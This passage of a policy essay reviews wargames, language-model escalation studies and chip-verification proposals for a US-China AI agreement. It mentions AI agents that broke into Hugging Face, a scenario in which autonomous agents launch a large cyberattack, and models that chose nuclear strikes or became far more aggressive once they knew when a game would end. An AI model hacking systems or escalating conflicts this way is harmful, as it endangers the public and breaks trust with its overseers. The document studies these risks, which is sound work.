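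Players had trouble deciding whether to believe either claim. They often wanted to speed up American companies by investing in them, relaxing energy rules or giving them access to secret government data. Those who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even if it required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players' views on how large and lasting the advantage would be also affected how seriously they considered steps that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about the dangers of AI itself were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

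This supports Karl Mueller's argument that beliefs about AGI matter even when they are wrong. But it is weak evidence that the beliefs cause the aggression, because the players held their beliefs before the game. Someone who already distrusts China may be more likely both to expect a decisive first-mover advantage and to recommend a tough response. To test whether the beliefs cause the aggression, RAND could give half its groups an intelligence report saying the winner's lead would last and the other half a report saying it would not.

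No one played China either. The Chinese programme was scripted, so players could recommend steps that might alarm Beijing without finding out how a Chinese team would respond. The exercise could therefore show, at most, how one side might start a spiral, but not how the two sides would react to each other.

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times. Players faced a huge cyberattack from an unknown source and learned about a week later, in game time, that AI agents acting on their own had caused it. Before they learned this, players who suspected China wanted very different responses from those who suspected terrorists or a rogue AI, and many of the proposed responses were incompatible. Above all, players asked for a faster way to identify the attacker.

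Smith and colleagues published their report in 2025, the year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The real attack was much smaller than the simulated one, but it also left people unsure of the cause for about a week. The exercise was too optimistic in letting players wait for their own government to identify the cause, since Hugging Face had to learn it from OpenAI.

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games, run between June 2025 and April 2026, in which attribution was also too slow. In the games' scenario, China exploits American anger about AI and lost jobs, and physical attacks on AI infrastructure follow. Players struggled to tell protest from foreign influence and to agree on a response in time for it to be useful. The scenario writers deliberately made protest and foreign influence hard to distinguish, so the games don't show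 how often real attacks will be ambiguous. But they do suggest that experienced Americans lack a good plan for responding to an ambiguous attack.

In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe another exercise, which they ran ten times, about an AI-designed virus that escaped by accident. The 119 participants included senior government officials. The exercise is one of the better-documented ones, but it deals more with misuse of AI than with rivalry between states.

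RAND has also built games about the rivalry itself. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) presents a game about how the arrival of AGI could change relations between states. Breakwater, a newer two-player game, is about when one competitor would use cyberattacks or military force to slow the other down, and how beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks players will take. Burdette and Demelash tried to answer the same questions by argument. Breakwater is a promising way to study preventive attack, but RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) offers only "initial observations and hypotheses" from early plays, so it is too early to use the game as evidence that such an attack is likely or unlikely.

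### What if players don't know how good the rival's AI is?

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran an experiment on this question in early 2023. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes how 29 players, each with at least ten years of experience in national security, advised a fictional nuclear power, Green State, whose ally had a dispute at sea with another nuclear power, Purple State. CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups and kept everything the same except what they knew about Purple's military AI. One group received an intelligence estimate of it, and the other knew only that Purple had such AI.

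Purple's moves followed a script that grew more violent whatever the players did. In the first round, players chose three responses from a list of 24 diplomatic, economic, military and information measures. In the second, Purple launched a limited missile strike on Green's ally. By the third, Purple had attacked both countries with conventional weapons, hit Green's early-warning radars and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

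Knowing about the rival's AI mostly made no statistically significant difference. Both groups combined diplomacy with other kinds of pressure and gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation. The exception was the third round, when players who knew about Purple's AI recommended limited strikes, while those who didn't recommended heavier but still non-nuclear ones. Some argued that they had to escalate to end the fighting.

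The two groups may also have differed in the first round. CSIS graded each measure from one to six by severity. Uninformed players chose a grade-three measure 60 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for informed players. The uninformed players seemed to be testing what Purple could do. Informed players chose the mildest grade ten times, compared with four for uninformed players, apparently because they trusted Purple's AI to notice a weak signal. If all the choices were independent, chance would produce a gap as large as the one at grade three only about 3 percent of the time. But each player made three choices, which may not have been independent, and a gap could have appeared at any of the six grades, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

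The experiment was too small for its negative results to be good evidence of no effect. Even if ignorance of a rival's AI doubled the share of players who chose an aggressive response, from 30 to 60 percent, a standard test with 29 players in two groups would miss the difference roughly two times in three.

CSIS concluded that the results run counter to the claim that AI creates a security dilemma. But the experiment could not show what AI itself does, because every player faced a rival with military AI and only the players' knowledge of that AI varied. CSIS accepts that future studies should include a rival with no AI. The players' discussions also sound much like a security dilemma. Uninformed players worried that sending more surveillance aircraft and other sensors to learn about Purple's AI would pressure Purple to deploy forces in return, but they sent them anyway.

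*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, reported on a much larger set of games, in which 580 players faced a crisis between nuclear powers. Some teams learned that their nuclear command network might be vulnerable to cyberattack, and some learned that they had access to the rival's. Teams with access were the greater danger, because they became overconfident and attacked the rival's nuclear forces more aggressively. Fear of being vulnerable did not push teams to use nuclear weapons first, but vulnerable teams were more inclined to automate their nuclear forces or let commanders launch without further orders.

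These games concerned cyber weapons, not AI, but they are the best available evidence on whether players who fear for their deterrent rush to strike. They count against the simplest version of Schelling's argument. They are consistent with the third round of the CSIS game, where uncertainty led to heavier conventional attacks, because nobody in that round had to decide whether to fire nuclear weapons first. They also suggest that a crisis may lead to automation as well as result from it.

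RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Wong and colleagues, looked at machines that make their own decisions. In a game about a future confrontation in East Asia, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Johnson and Scharre fear this outcome, but there was no matching game with slower weapons, so nobody can say how much of the escalation came from speed. Wong and colleagues also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals meant to calm a crisis.

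### Language models as presidents

Since 2024, researchers have also had language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the leaders. Models can play many more games than generals can, and researchers can read the reasons the models write down. The results are most useful as a warning about the advice a model might give a commander.

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). In each game, copies of one model ran eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, starting from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated at times, in ways that were hard to predict, and some occasionally used nuclear weapons. The most erratic was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm.

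The researchers measured escalation by giving each action a score, and the scores they chose affect how alarming the results look. A nuclear attack counted for 60 points and military posturing for 4, so one nuclear attack raised a country's score as much as 15 acts of posturing. But they calculated the scores afterwards, so the scoring cannot explain why the models chose those actions. Rivera and colleagues suggested that the models' training data contained much more writing about how wars escalate than about how leaders avoid them.

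*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared the choices of AI models with those of 214 national security experts in the same simulated crisis. In a game that Schneider's group at Stanford's Hoover Institution had developed, the experts formed teams to advise the American president during a confrontation with China over Taiwan. The organisers varied the accuracy of an AI-enabled weapon and its crews' level of training. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed on particular actions and could be more aggressive. When the researchers asked a model to write out the team's discussion before deciding, the imaginary advisers agreed with each other far too readily. Telling the model that the advisers were all pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference.

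Although such extreme descriptions made little difference to the models' answers, the wording of a prompt can matter. A follow-up by Aryan Shrivastava, Jessica Hullman and Lamparth found that models gave inconsistent answers to the same crisis, and that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could alter the answers more than the randomness in how models choose their words. A single game with a single prompt therefore reveals little about what a model would usually do.

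In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played once against a copy of itself, for 21 games in all. On every turn, a model announced a planned action and then chose an action, which could be different from the one it had announced. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the game sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more violent one.

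At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for battlefields, in 20 of the 21 games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever chose to surrender or make a concession, although eight of the options allowed it. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to back down.

GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that it won none of them. When it knew on which turn the game would end, it became far more aggressive and won 75 percent. A researcher who had tested it only without deadlines would have greatly underestimated how aggressive it could be.

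Under Payne's deadline, GPT-5.2 had as much time to think on each turn as before, but it knew there would be no later turn on which to recover or to suffer for its aggression. The same thing happens in the repeated race that Abraham and colleagues modelled. The deadline games are therefore better evidence about a race that leaders think AGI will soon end than about the short decision time a president has when missiles are on their way. Payne's crises also differed in what was at stake, and with so few games it is hard to attribute the whole change to the deadline.

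The rules probably contributed to the escalation too. Payne's game had winners and losers, and a model that made concessions was likely to lose. The accident rule made some crises worse than either side had chosen. But the models had other ways to compete, and the rules didn't require them to use nuclear weapons so often. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released stronger models since then, and these results may not apply to them.

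### Comparing the games

The games differ most in whether anybody was free to play the rival and in what the organisers changed from one run to the next:

| Game | Who played the rival? | What changed between runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Another team of people | The players, the facilitator and everything they decided |
| Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency | Nobody | The players |
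| CSIS's crisis game | A script | What players knew about the rival's AI |
| Payne's nuclear crises | A language model | The models, the crisis and the deadline |

Intelligence Rising comes closest to a real race because each team reacts to the others, but so many things change at once that nobody can tell what caused a war. The CSIS game can identify a cause, but only by using a rival that never responds to restraint. Players faced a missile strike in the second round whether they had behaved peacefully or aggressively in the first, so a game of this kind cannot show whether reassurance works.

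These problems are common in war gaming. Contributors to War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, complain that most games presented as analytical have too few runs, inadequate controls and no proper accounting for bias. They accept that the main reason is a lack of money and people. Replacing human players with language models avoids the shortage, but it also removes the people whose behaviour the games are supposed to study.

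None of the games with human players isolated the effect of time pressure. Talks often collapsed in the last turns of Intelligence Rising, but by then the teams also had more powerful technology, more reason to distrust each other and less to gain from waiting. RAND gives every group the same two hours. To test the claim that AI makes crises more dangerous by leaving leaders less time, an experiment could give teams the same evidence but allow some five minutes to answer a warning and others an hour. This would be fairly cheap to run.

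The value of even a large experiment of this kind would depend on whether its players behave like the people who would really decide. Players don't have to live with the consequences of a war, and experts who advise a leader may not choose what the leader would. In *The Bomb* (2020), the journalist Fred Kaplan describes how two groups of officials in the Obama administration played out the same crisis. In the scenario, Russia had invaded one of the Baltic states and then fired a small nuclear weapon at NATO forces. The deputies of the senior officials played first and decided to respond with conventional weapons only. About a month later, the senior officials chose a nuclear strike on Belarus, a Russian ally that had taken no part in the attack.

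## What could verification show, and how fast would it have to work?

When teams in the Intelligence Rising games agreed to slow down, at least one usually cheated. Real governments would also expect each other to cheat, so a serious agreement to limit frontier AI would need verification, meaning checks that do not rely on the other side's word.

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors would have to establish that a country's declarations cover all the computing at known sites, that the declarations are true, and that the country has no hidden site large enough to matter. Most proposals concentrate on compute because it is the easiest ingredient to count. An algorithm can be copied onto a memory stick, but training a frontier model takes thousands of chips that very few companies can make.

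Yonadav Shavit laid out the basic design in 2023 in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in their memory. Developers would keep a record of each training run detailed enough to show how it produced those weights. Governments would track chips from the factory so that nobody could stockpile unregistered ones. An inspector could then pick some chips, read their snapshots and ask the developer to account for each one. A secret training run on registered chips would leave snapshots that no record explained. Much of the later work adds back-up methods in case inspectors cannot trust the chips or find them all.

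### Counting and locating the chips

New chips are the easiest to register. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that one company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC makes almost all the most advanced chips, and only three companies make the memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at the factories could record each chip and follow it through packaging and shipping to a data centre. Governments already watch this supply chain to enforce export controls, but the United States and China have no shared register. China would also have to admit inspectors to its chip factories.

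Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch could trace 15.7 million of them to the company that owned them, and another 1.1 million were in China with owners it could not name. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for even after more work. That would limit the size of any hidden cluster, but the limit is too high to be reassuring.

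Each country would also learn from a complete register how much compute its rival has and where it is, so a government that fears sabotage would see the register as a list of targets.

A trusted server can check that a registered chip is where its owner says by sending it a challenge that only that chip can answer and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within four milliseconds of the challenge must be within 400 kilometres of the server. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem farther away. But the chip answers using a secret key, and anyone who extracts that key can answer from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think current chips probably aren't secure enough to prevent this.

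*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates such timing checks as non-invasive. Export inspectors don't use them yet, but could build them with existing technology. A live video tour directed by an auditor is closer to established practice and reveals more about the site. The paper suggests that export controls could serve as a trial for later international agreements. This would be a useful test of the technology, but it wouldn't test the politics well because a mutual agreement would also require American chips to respond to timing checks from Chinese servers.

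### Checking what the chips are doing

Chips could keep the records themselves, as Shavit proposed. Some already have secure boot, which lets them start only approved software, and can issue a signed statement of what they are running. Baker and colleagues think that on-chip records could eventually give inspectors the clearest view. But a Chinese inspector would have to trust that chips designed by Nvidia contained no hidden way to falsify records from American data centres, and an American inspector would have the same worry about Huawei's. Many chips now in use may also be too insecure for this and need replacing.

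Inspectors who don't trust the chips could attach their own devices, called network taps, to the cables between them. The taps would copy the data that the chips exchange and check whether it fits the work the owner declared. Some versions could go onto existing machines, though the strongest would need redesigned hardware. The traffic can include model weights and customers' data, so sealed equipment would have to process it and release only a fingerprint, a short code that changes if the data change. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes such a gateway, but only as a schematic design. Amodo, an engineering firm, reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot on one rack of Nvidia chips. Amodo has an interest in the technology's success, and its pilot is far smaller than a large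 data centre.

Power meters and other sensors would reveal much less about a company's secrets. They could show roughly how hard the chips were working, which inspectors could compare with the declared work. If a site did 90 units of computing in a month and its declared work accounted for only 70, the owner would have to explain the other 20. The method is weakest when the amount of secret work is small, because it can fall within the error of the estimate. Baker and colleagues list predicting a job's power use among the unsolved problems.

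Inspectors could check the declarations themselves by re-running parts of the training. A developer saves its model at regular intervals and commits to a fingerprint of each saved version before it knows which ones inspectors will choose. The inspectors pick a stretch of training at random, repeat it from the version saved at its start using the declared data, and check whether the result matches the version saved at its end. If 5 percent of the stretches are false, re-running 60 of them gives a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. If only 0.1 percent are false, inspectors need to re-run about 3,000 for the same chance.

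Inspectors who re-run training must allow a margin of error, because the same calculation can come out slightly differently on different chips. A developer could try to hide cheating within that margin, or might design data or code to pass the test. The inspectors also need the weights and the training data, so both sides would have to guard the cluster that does the checking, and neither government has built one. A successful re-run proves only that the declared training took place. Inspectors would still need taps or power readings to rule out a second job on the same chips.

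The most demanding arrangement would put every AI chip in a monitored data centre, with resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and the right to visit at short notice. Inspectors who were still unsure could have the power cut and check that it stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as technically sufficient for declared sites, and most of it needs no new invention. But it also reveals the most to inspectors, and in Coe and Vaynman's account, states refuse inspections because they fear such exposure.

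Baker and colleagues think states could eventually develop six largely independent kinds of checks, each able to verify compliance by itself, so that one could catch what another missed. But they expect cheaters to find ways around the technical checks until research has advanced much further. They also consider only work that uses thousands of chips for several months.

### Finding hidden sites

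Two governments could monitor every declared chip and still miss a site that one of them had never declared. Satellites can search for such sites without anyone's permission, mostly by looking for cooling equipment. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, a program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every one that used more than 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level. Ten megawatts is enough to power about 10,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips.

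Whether a smaller site matters depends on what the agreement forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban training runs above a set number of arithmetic operations. The limit is 10²⁴ operations in one proposal, 10²⁵ in another, and 10²⁷ in the other two. The table shows how long hidden sites would take to exceed two of these limits, assuming each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's top speed.

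| H100s at the hidden site | How it looks from outside | Time to 10²⁵ operations | Time to 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very large cooling plant, difficult to conceal | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | Small building with unusually large cooling equipment | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 100 | Shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 years | 790 years |

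Satellites could therefore detect violations of a 10²⁷ limit, unless the owner works hard to hide the site. If the limit were 10²⁵, an owner could break the agreement in less than a year using a building that passes for a hospital. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a determined state might hide between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, but they found little research on concealment, and intelligence agencies may be better at finding sites than the published work suggests.

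Electricity records have similar limits. By one estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, few enough to check one by one. It has 10,000 to 30,000 that use more than a tenth of a megawatt, but many ordinary businesses use that much too. An inspector would also need the records from power companies, which the suspected government could order to lie.

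Staff may report secret projects that satellites cannot detect. Suppose that a project employs 200 people and that each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them reports it that year is 87 percent. With 20 people it is 18 percent, and secret projects will need fewer people if AI takes over more of the research. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, but doubt that anyone can say how well they would work, because a government will choose loyal staff and threaten those who talk. Interviews with scientists are equally easy to start, but their usefulness depends on how well the scientists can lie.

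Intelligence agencies already combine information from satellites, spies and intercepted messages. A government can use this information without any agreement, but it may be unable to show its evidence to others without exposing its sources. It could respond to a secret finding but might not convince others that the response was justified.

### What compute cannot show

Even perfect monitoring of chips would show only how a country had used them, not what it planned to do next. The logs of a model that finds software flaws look the same whether its owner plans to repair the flaws or exploit them, and those plans can change after inspectors leave.

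Inspectors can check a proxy for safety, such as the size of a training run or a model's score on a test for dangerous skills. Scher and Thiergart use training compute this way because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to write a rule that directly requires it. But a country can comply with a limit on the proxy and still build something dangerous. This difficulty is greatest with weapons. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025) concludes that detailed rules for AI in mobile military devices face severe political obstacles, even though checks on data centres look achievable.

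Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone might not cover a project to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman argue that such a project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and would be separate from the rest of the economy. That would be true of a dedicated national project on its own site, but today the companies that train the most advanced models also sell them to office workers.

Compute also becomes a worse measure of danger as algorithms improve. Suppose that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. A capability that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take 10²⁶ a little over three years from now, and a hidden site with 10,000 chips could then reach it in under ten months instead of eight years. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit, and each new limit would be within reach of smaller sites. New methods of training across scattered sites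 add to the problem, because a cheat would no longer need one large building.

An agreement could also restrict research on algorithms, but that is much harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that chip monitoring can stop a country from using a forbidden algorithm in its monitored data centres, which would probably include all the largest ones, but not from developing the algorithm and training a model with it at a small secret site.

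A limit on training also misses inference, the use of a finished model, which is much of what companies now do with their chips. As with Kimi K3, a model below the limit may become more dangerous if its owner gives it more compute. Training also increasingly includes inference, because in reinforcement learning a model produces many answers and learns from their scores. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the division of compute between training and inference among the things inspectors could check now or soon. But inspectors could know that half a country's chips are doing inference without knowing whether those chips are being used to serve customers or to design weapons. To find out, they would have to examine the questions people ask the model, which customers and governments want to keep private.

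### How long would a country have to respond?

Detecting a breakout is of little use if the other side has no time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to calculate that time. Gan imagines two countries, one six months behind the other, that have agreed to stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. The response window is the time the leader has to respond if the follower secretly resumes work on capabilities.

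The follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, twice its original lag, because it learns less from the leader as it gets closer. If the speeds stayed constant, the catch-up time would be

$$T=\frac{1}{\delta}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$$

where $G$ is the gap in capability, $\delta$ is the share of that gap the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, and $a$ is the speed of its own research. In Gan's example, learning from the leader accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress at first. As the gap narrows, the follower has to rely more on its own slower research.

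During the pause, the two countries stop improving their models but keep adding chips. Gan assumes compute doubles every six months and four times as much compute doubles the speed of research. A secret programme that starts a year into the pause can therefore do research twice as fast as one that starts on the first day. The catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 after one year and 5.74 after two, although the visible gap between the countries has not changed. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a violation would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later.

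To work out how much monitoring the agreement needs, Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it breaks out and gets away with it, and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats and is caught in time ends up in the race. If inspectors make an average of $m$ findings a month and the response window is $w$ months, the cheat escapes detection with probability $e^{-mw}$. Cheating does not pay as long as

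$$3.2\,e^{-mw}+1.0\,(1-e^{-mw})\le 2.5$$

which means that $m$ must be at least $0.383/w$. A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring, but monitoring costs each country $27m$. Since a country can always refuse the agreement and race for a payoff of 1.0, it will sign only if $2.5-27m$ is at least 1.0. This caps $m$ at 0.0556 findings a month, or one every 18 months. The two conditions are compatible only while the window is at least $0.383/0.0556$, or 6.89 months. In Gan's example it drops below that after 18.9 months:

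| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of complying, after monitoring costs (racing = 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

At the minimum rate of monitoring, inspectors catch only 32 percent of breakouts in time. That is enough to deter a calculating government, because it loses 1.5 if caught and gains only 0.7 over compliance if not. The 32 percent chance of the loss offsets the 68 percent chance of the gain.

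This is a much weaker assurance than most leaders would want. An American president might well refuse a deal under which two out of three Chinese breakouts would succeed, even if economists told him that China had no reason to attempt one. Catching 90 percent of breakouts at the start of the pause would take 0.19 findings a month. That is about three and a half times the most monitoring either country would accept, which would catch just under half. Monitoring would have to become about 70 percent cheaper for the countries to reach 90 percent at the same total cost.

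The 18.9 months are also very sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
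| The leader expects 55 percent of control after a race, instead of 50 | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Cannot start |

The figure of 31.8 depends partly on the length of the pause, which Gan assumes is 36 months. By month 31.8, a cheat no longer has time to catch up before development restarts. The last row is the most worrying for the United States and China, because an agreement becomes harder as the rivals become more equal. A follower with the leader's compute could catch up in 4.4 months.

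Gan's study is a working paper with an illustrative calibration, and he says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control. Some of the alternatives he tries change the results greatly. When he replaces his chosen risks with those of the scenario he is modelling, in which a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before then, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than join such a dangerous race, and the rival would know it. After about six months of safety research, the race becomes survivable enough to make the threat of joining it believable.

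The model also assumes that every finding is true and that both governments accept it. Real inspectors would raise false alarms, and a government that restarted development because of one would end the agreement by mistake. The model includes the financial cost of monitoring but not the loss of military secrets. Gan also leaves out the final sprint that Tan thinks accurate monitoring could set off.

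Catching up with a paused leader may also not be decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first after the pause ends. His result therefore applies only if a temporary lead is worth having, for example because a country could use it to cripple its rival's programme.

Gan's finding that breakout gets faster over time is more believable than the specific dates. If chips keep accumulating during a pause, a later breakout will take less time, so monitoring that was fast enough at the start will eventually be too slow. But Gan assumes that compute keeps growing. Breakout times would shrink more slowly under an agreement that also limited chip production, and would barely shrink under one that stopped it.

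### Could a pause last five years?

The most detailed plan for a long pause is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo. It describes what the group thinks governments should do, not what it expects them to do. In this "Plan A", as Gan summarises it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of the best human experts, and start again in 2040. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, describes about ten years of research at that level, but also gives around 2040 as the expected end of the work.

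On Gan's assumptions, a five-year pause looks hopeless. In Plan A, the two countries raise the permitted level of AI together, so neither has a lead to protect it. For equal rivals, Gan measures the response window as the time a cheat needs to gain a decisive lead. If a decisive lead is 12 months of normal progress, the window starts at 12 months and shrinks to about 16 days by the end of the fifth year. Deterrence would then require 13 times as much monitoring as either country would pay for.

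But Gan's cheat can secretly use all its research chips, which Plan A is meant to prevent. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that each side's auditors could inspect. *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that the governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The group calculates that a cheat using only the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

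Gan's equations give a similar answer if one adapts them to a cheat whose hidden stock never grows. If it has hidden a share $h$ of its compute, and a decisive lead is $\Delta$ months of normal progress, the time it needs is

$$T=\frac{e^{\gamma\Delta}-1}{\gamma\sqrt{h}}$$

where $\gamma$, the monthly growth of research capacity in Gan's calibration, is about 0.058. With 1.5 percent hidden and a decisive lead of 12 months, this comes to almost 12 years. With 8 percent hidden it comes to about five years, the length of the pause. If six months' lead were decisive, even 1.5 percent would be enough in just under five years.

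The result depends even more on keeping new chips out of hidden sites. If the hidden stock also doubled every six months, 1.5 percent would give the cheating country a 12-month lead in a little over three years. Plan A is therefore right to focus so heavily on the chip factories. Koopmanschap and Barten reach the same conclusion for a different reason, which is that a country that controls all new chips has to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins.

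It is much less certain that governments could find 98.5 percent of the existing chips. Epoch has traced 78 percent to their owners, though governments could demand sales records that Epoch never saw. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that the project's members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

A government could also break out openly, by expelling the auditors and seizing the chips in its monitored data centres. Its rival would know at once but might have only weeks to respond. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo's group would make such a move useless by destroying the compute built since the deal. Each country's new data centres would either have kill switches that its rival controlled or be located in a third country, where the rival could destroy them without starting a war. These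 measures could deter a breakout, but they would also let a hostile government switch off its rival's AI industry, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

Kokotajlo's figures also cast doubt on Gan's estimate of the cost. He expects the first verification hardware to cost less than $10 billion and to add between 0.1 and 1 percent to the price of each new data centre. In Gan's example, monitoring takes away a third of the value of cooperation from the first day. If Kokotajlo is right, the expense of monitoring will not end the agreement, and the exposure of secrets is more likely to be the limiting factor.

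Estimates of how long a verification system would take to build vary with how good it has to be. *Introducing Plan A* says that the equipment for monitoring data centres could be ready in one to two years. Harack and colleagues say a few years, if governments make a serious effort. Neither estimate comes from anyone who has built such a system at full scale. A report by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that government and industry build a first fully verifiable data centre, and that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor compute without the other side's help.

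If the countries paused first and built the monitoring system afterwards, Gan's response window would shrink before monitoring began. After 18 months it would have fallen from 12 months to 7.1, barely above the minimum in his main example, and after two years it would be too short. Plan A avoids this by leaving about six years between the deal and the pause. Governments that decided to stop suddenly, after an accident or a frightening advance, would not have those years to build the system.

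The two governments would also have to decide quickly what a finding meant. Gan recounts that a 1989 US government paper on verifying the START nuclear treaty distinguished three tasks: collecting information, judging whether a violation mattered, and having a countermeasure ready in time. Most research on AI verification deals with collecting information. A few thousand unregistered chips could indicate smuggling or the start of a breakout, and the two governments might spend all the time they had to respond arguing about which it was. *AI 2040: Is It Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, criticizes the plan for explaining in detail how to make compute visible but including no procedures for making decisions.

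Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) believe that their plan to track chips and check their use, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. They accept that the political will does not exist and that new methods of building AI could weaken the plan. An agreement made in the next year or two would probably have to depend on satellites, sales records, visiting inspectors and whistleblowers, because those are available now. It would therefore need limits high enough that only a large site could break them.

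## Which signals can rivals believe when they cannot verify?

An agreement that relied on satellites, sales records and visiting inspectors would leave much of a rival's AI work unchecked. Each government would have to judge the unchecked work from what the rival says and does.

Promises alone reveal very little, even when both sides would prefer restraint, as the game theorist Robert Aumann explained in 1990. In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, a state gains from its rival's restraint whether it plans to hold back or to race, so a state that plans to race will promise restraint as readily as one that doesn't.

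A costly signal is more informative because a side with hostile aims would find it too expensive to imitate.

### What makes a signal costly

In a 1997 article, James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signals. A leader ties his hands by making a commitment that will hurt him if he breaks it, usually because voters or allies will punish him. He sinks costs by spending something he cannot get back, for example by moving troops to a frontier. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but this also makes war more likely because they then find it hard to back down.

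Fearon's model is about leaders who want to show that they will fight. A leader who wants to show that he is peaceful has an extra problem, because a hostile state may gain more from being trusted than a peaceful one does. Suppose trust is worth 30 to a peaceful state, which avoids a race, and 50 to a hostile one, which gets ahead while its rival relaxes. Both would give up 20 to be trusted, so a sacrifice of that size doesn't show which kind of state is making it. Raising the sacrifice to 40 makes matters worse, since only the hostile state would still make it. The signal works only if the peaceful state loses less than 30 by sending it and the hostile one would lose more than 50, so it has to be an act that interferes with hostile plans in particular.

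*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies this theory to AI. It uses Fearon's two kinds of signal and two more from the political scientist Kai Quek. Installment costs are those the sender must keep incurring. Reducible costs are those the sender incurs at the start but can recover later.

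A company can restrict its future choices by publicly promising to stop development if its safeguards are inadequate. But a reckless company could make the same promise if nobody would punish it for breaking it. Anthropic dropped such a pledge in February 2026 and still sold shares to the public nine months later, so the penalty seems to have been small. A law would bind a company more strongly because a court could enforce it.

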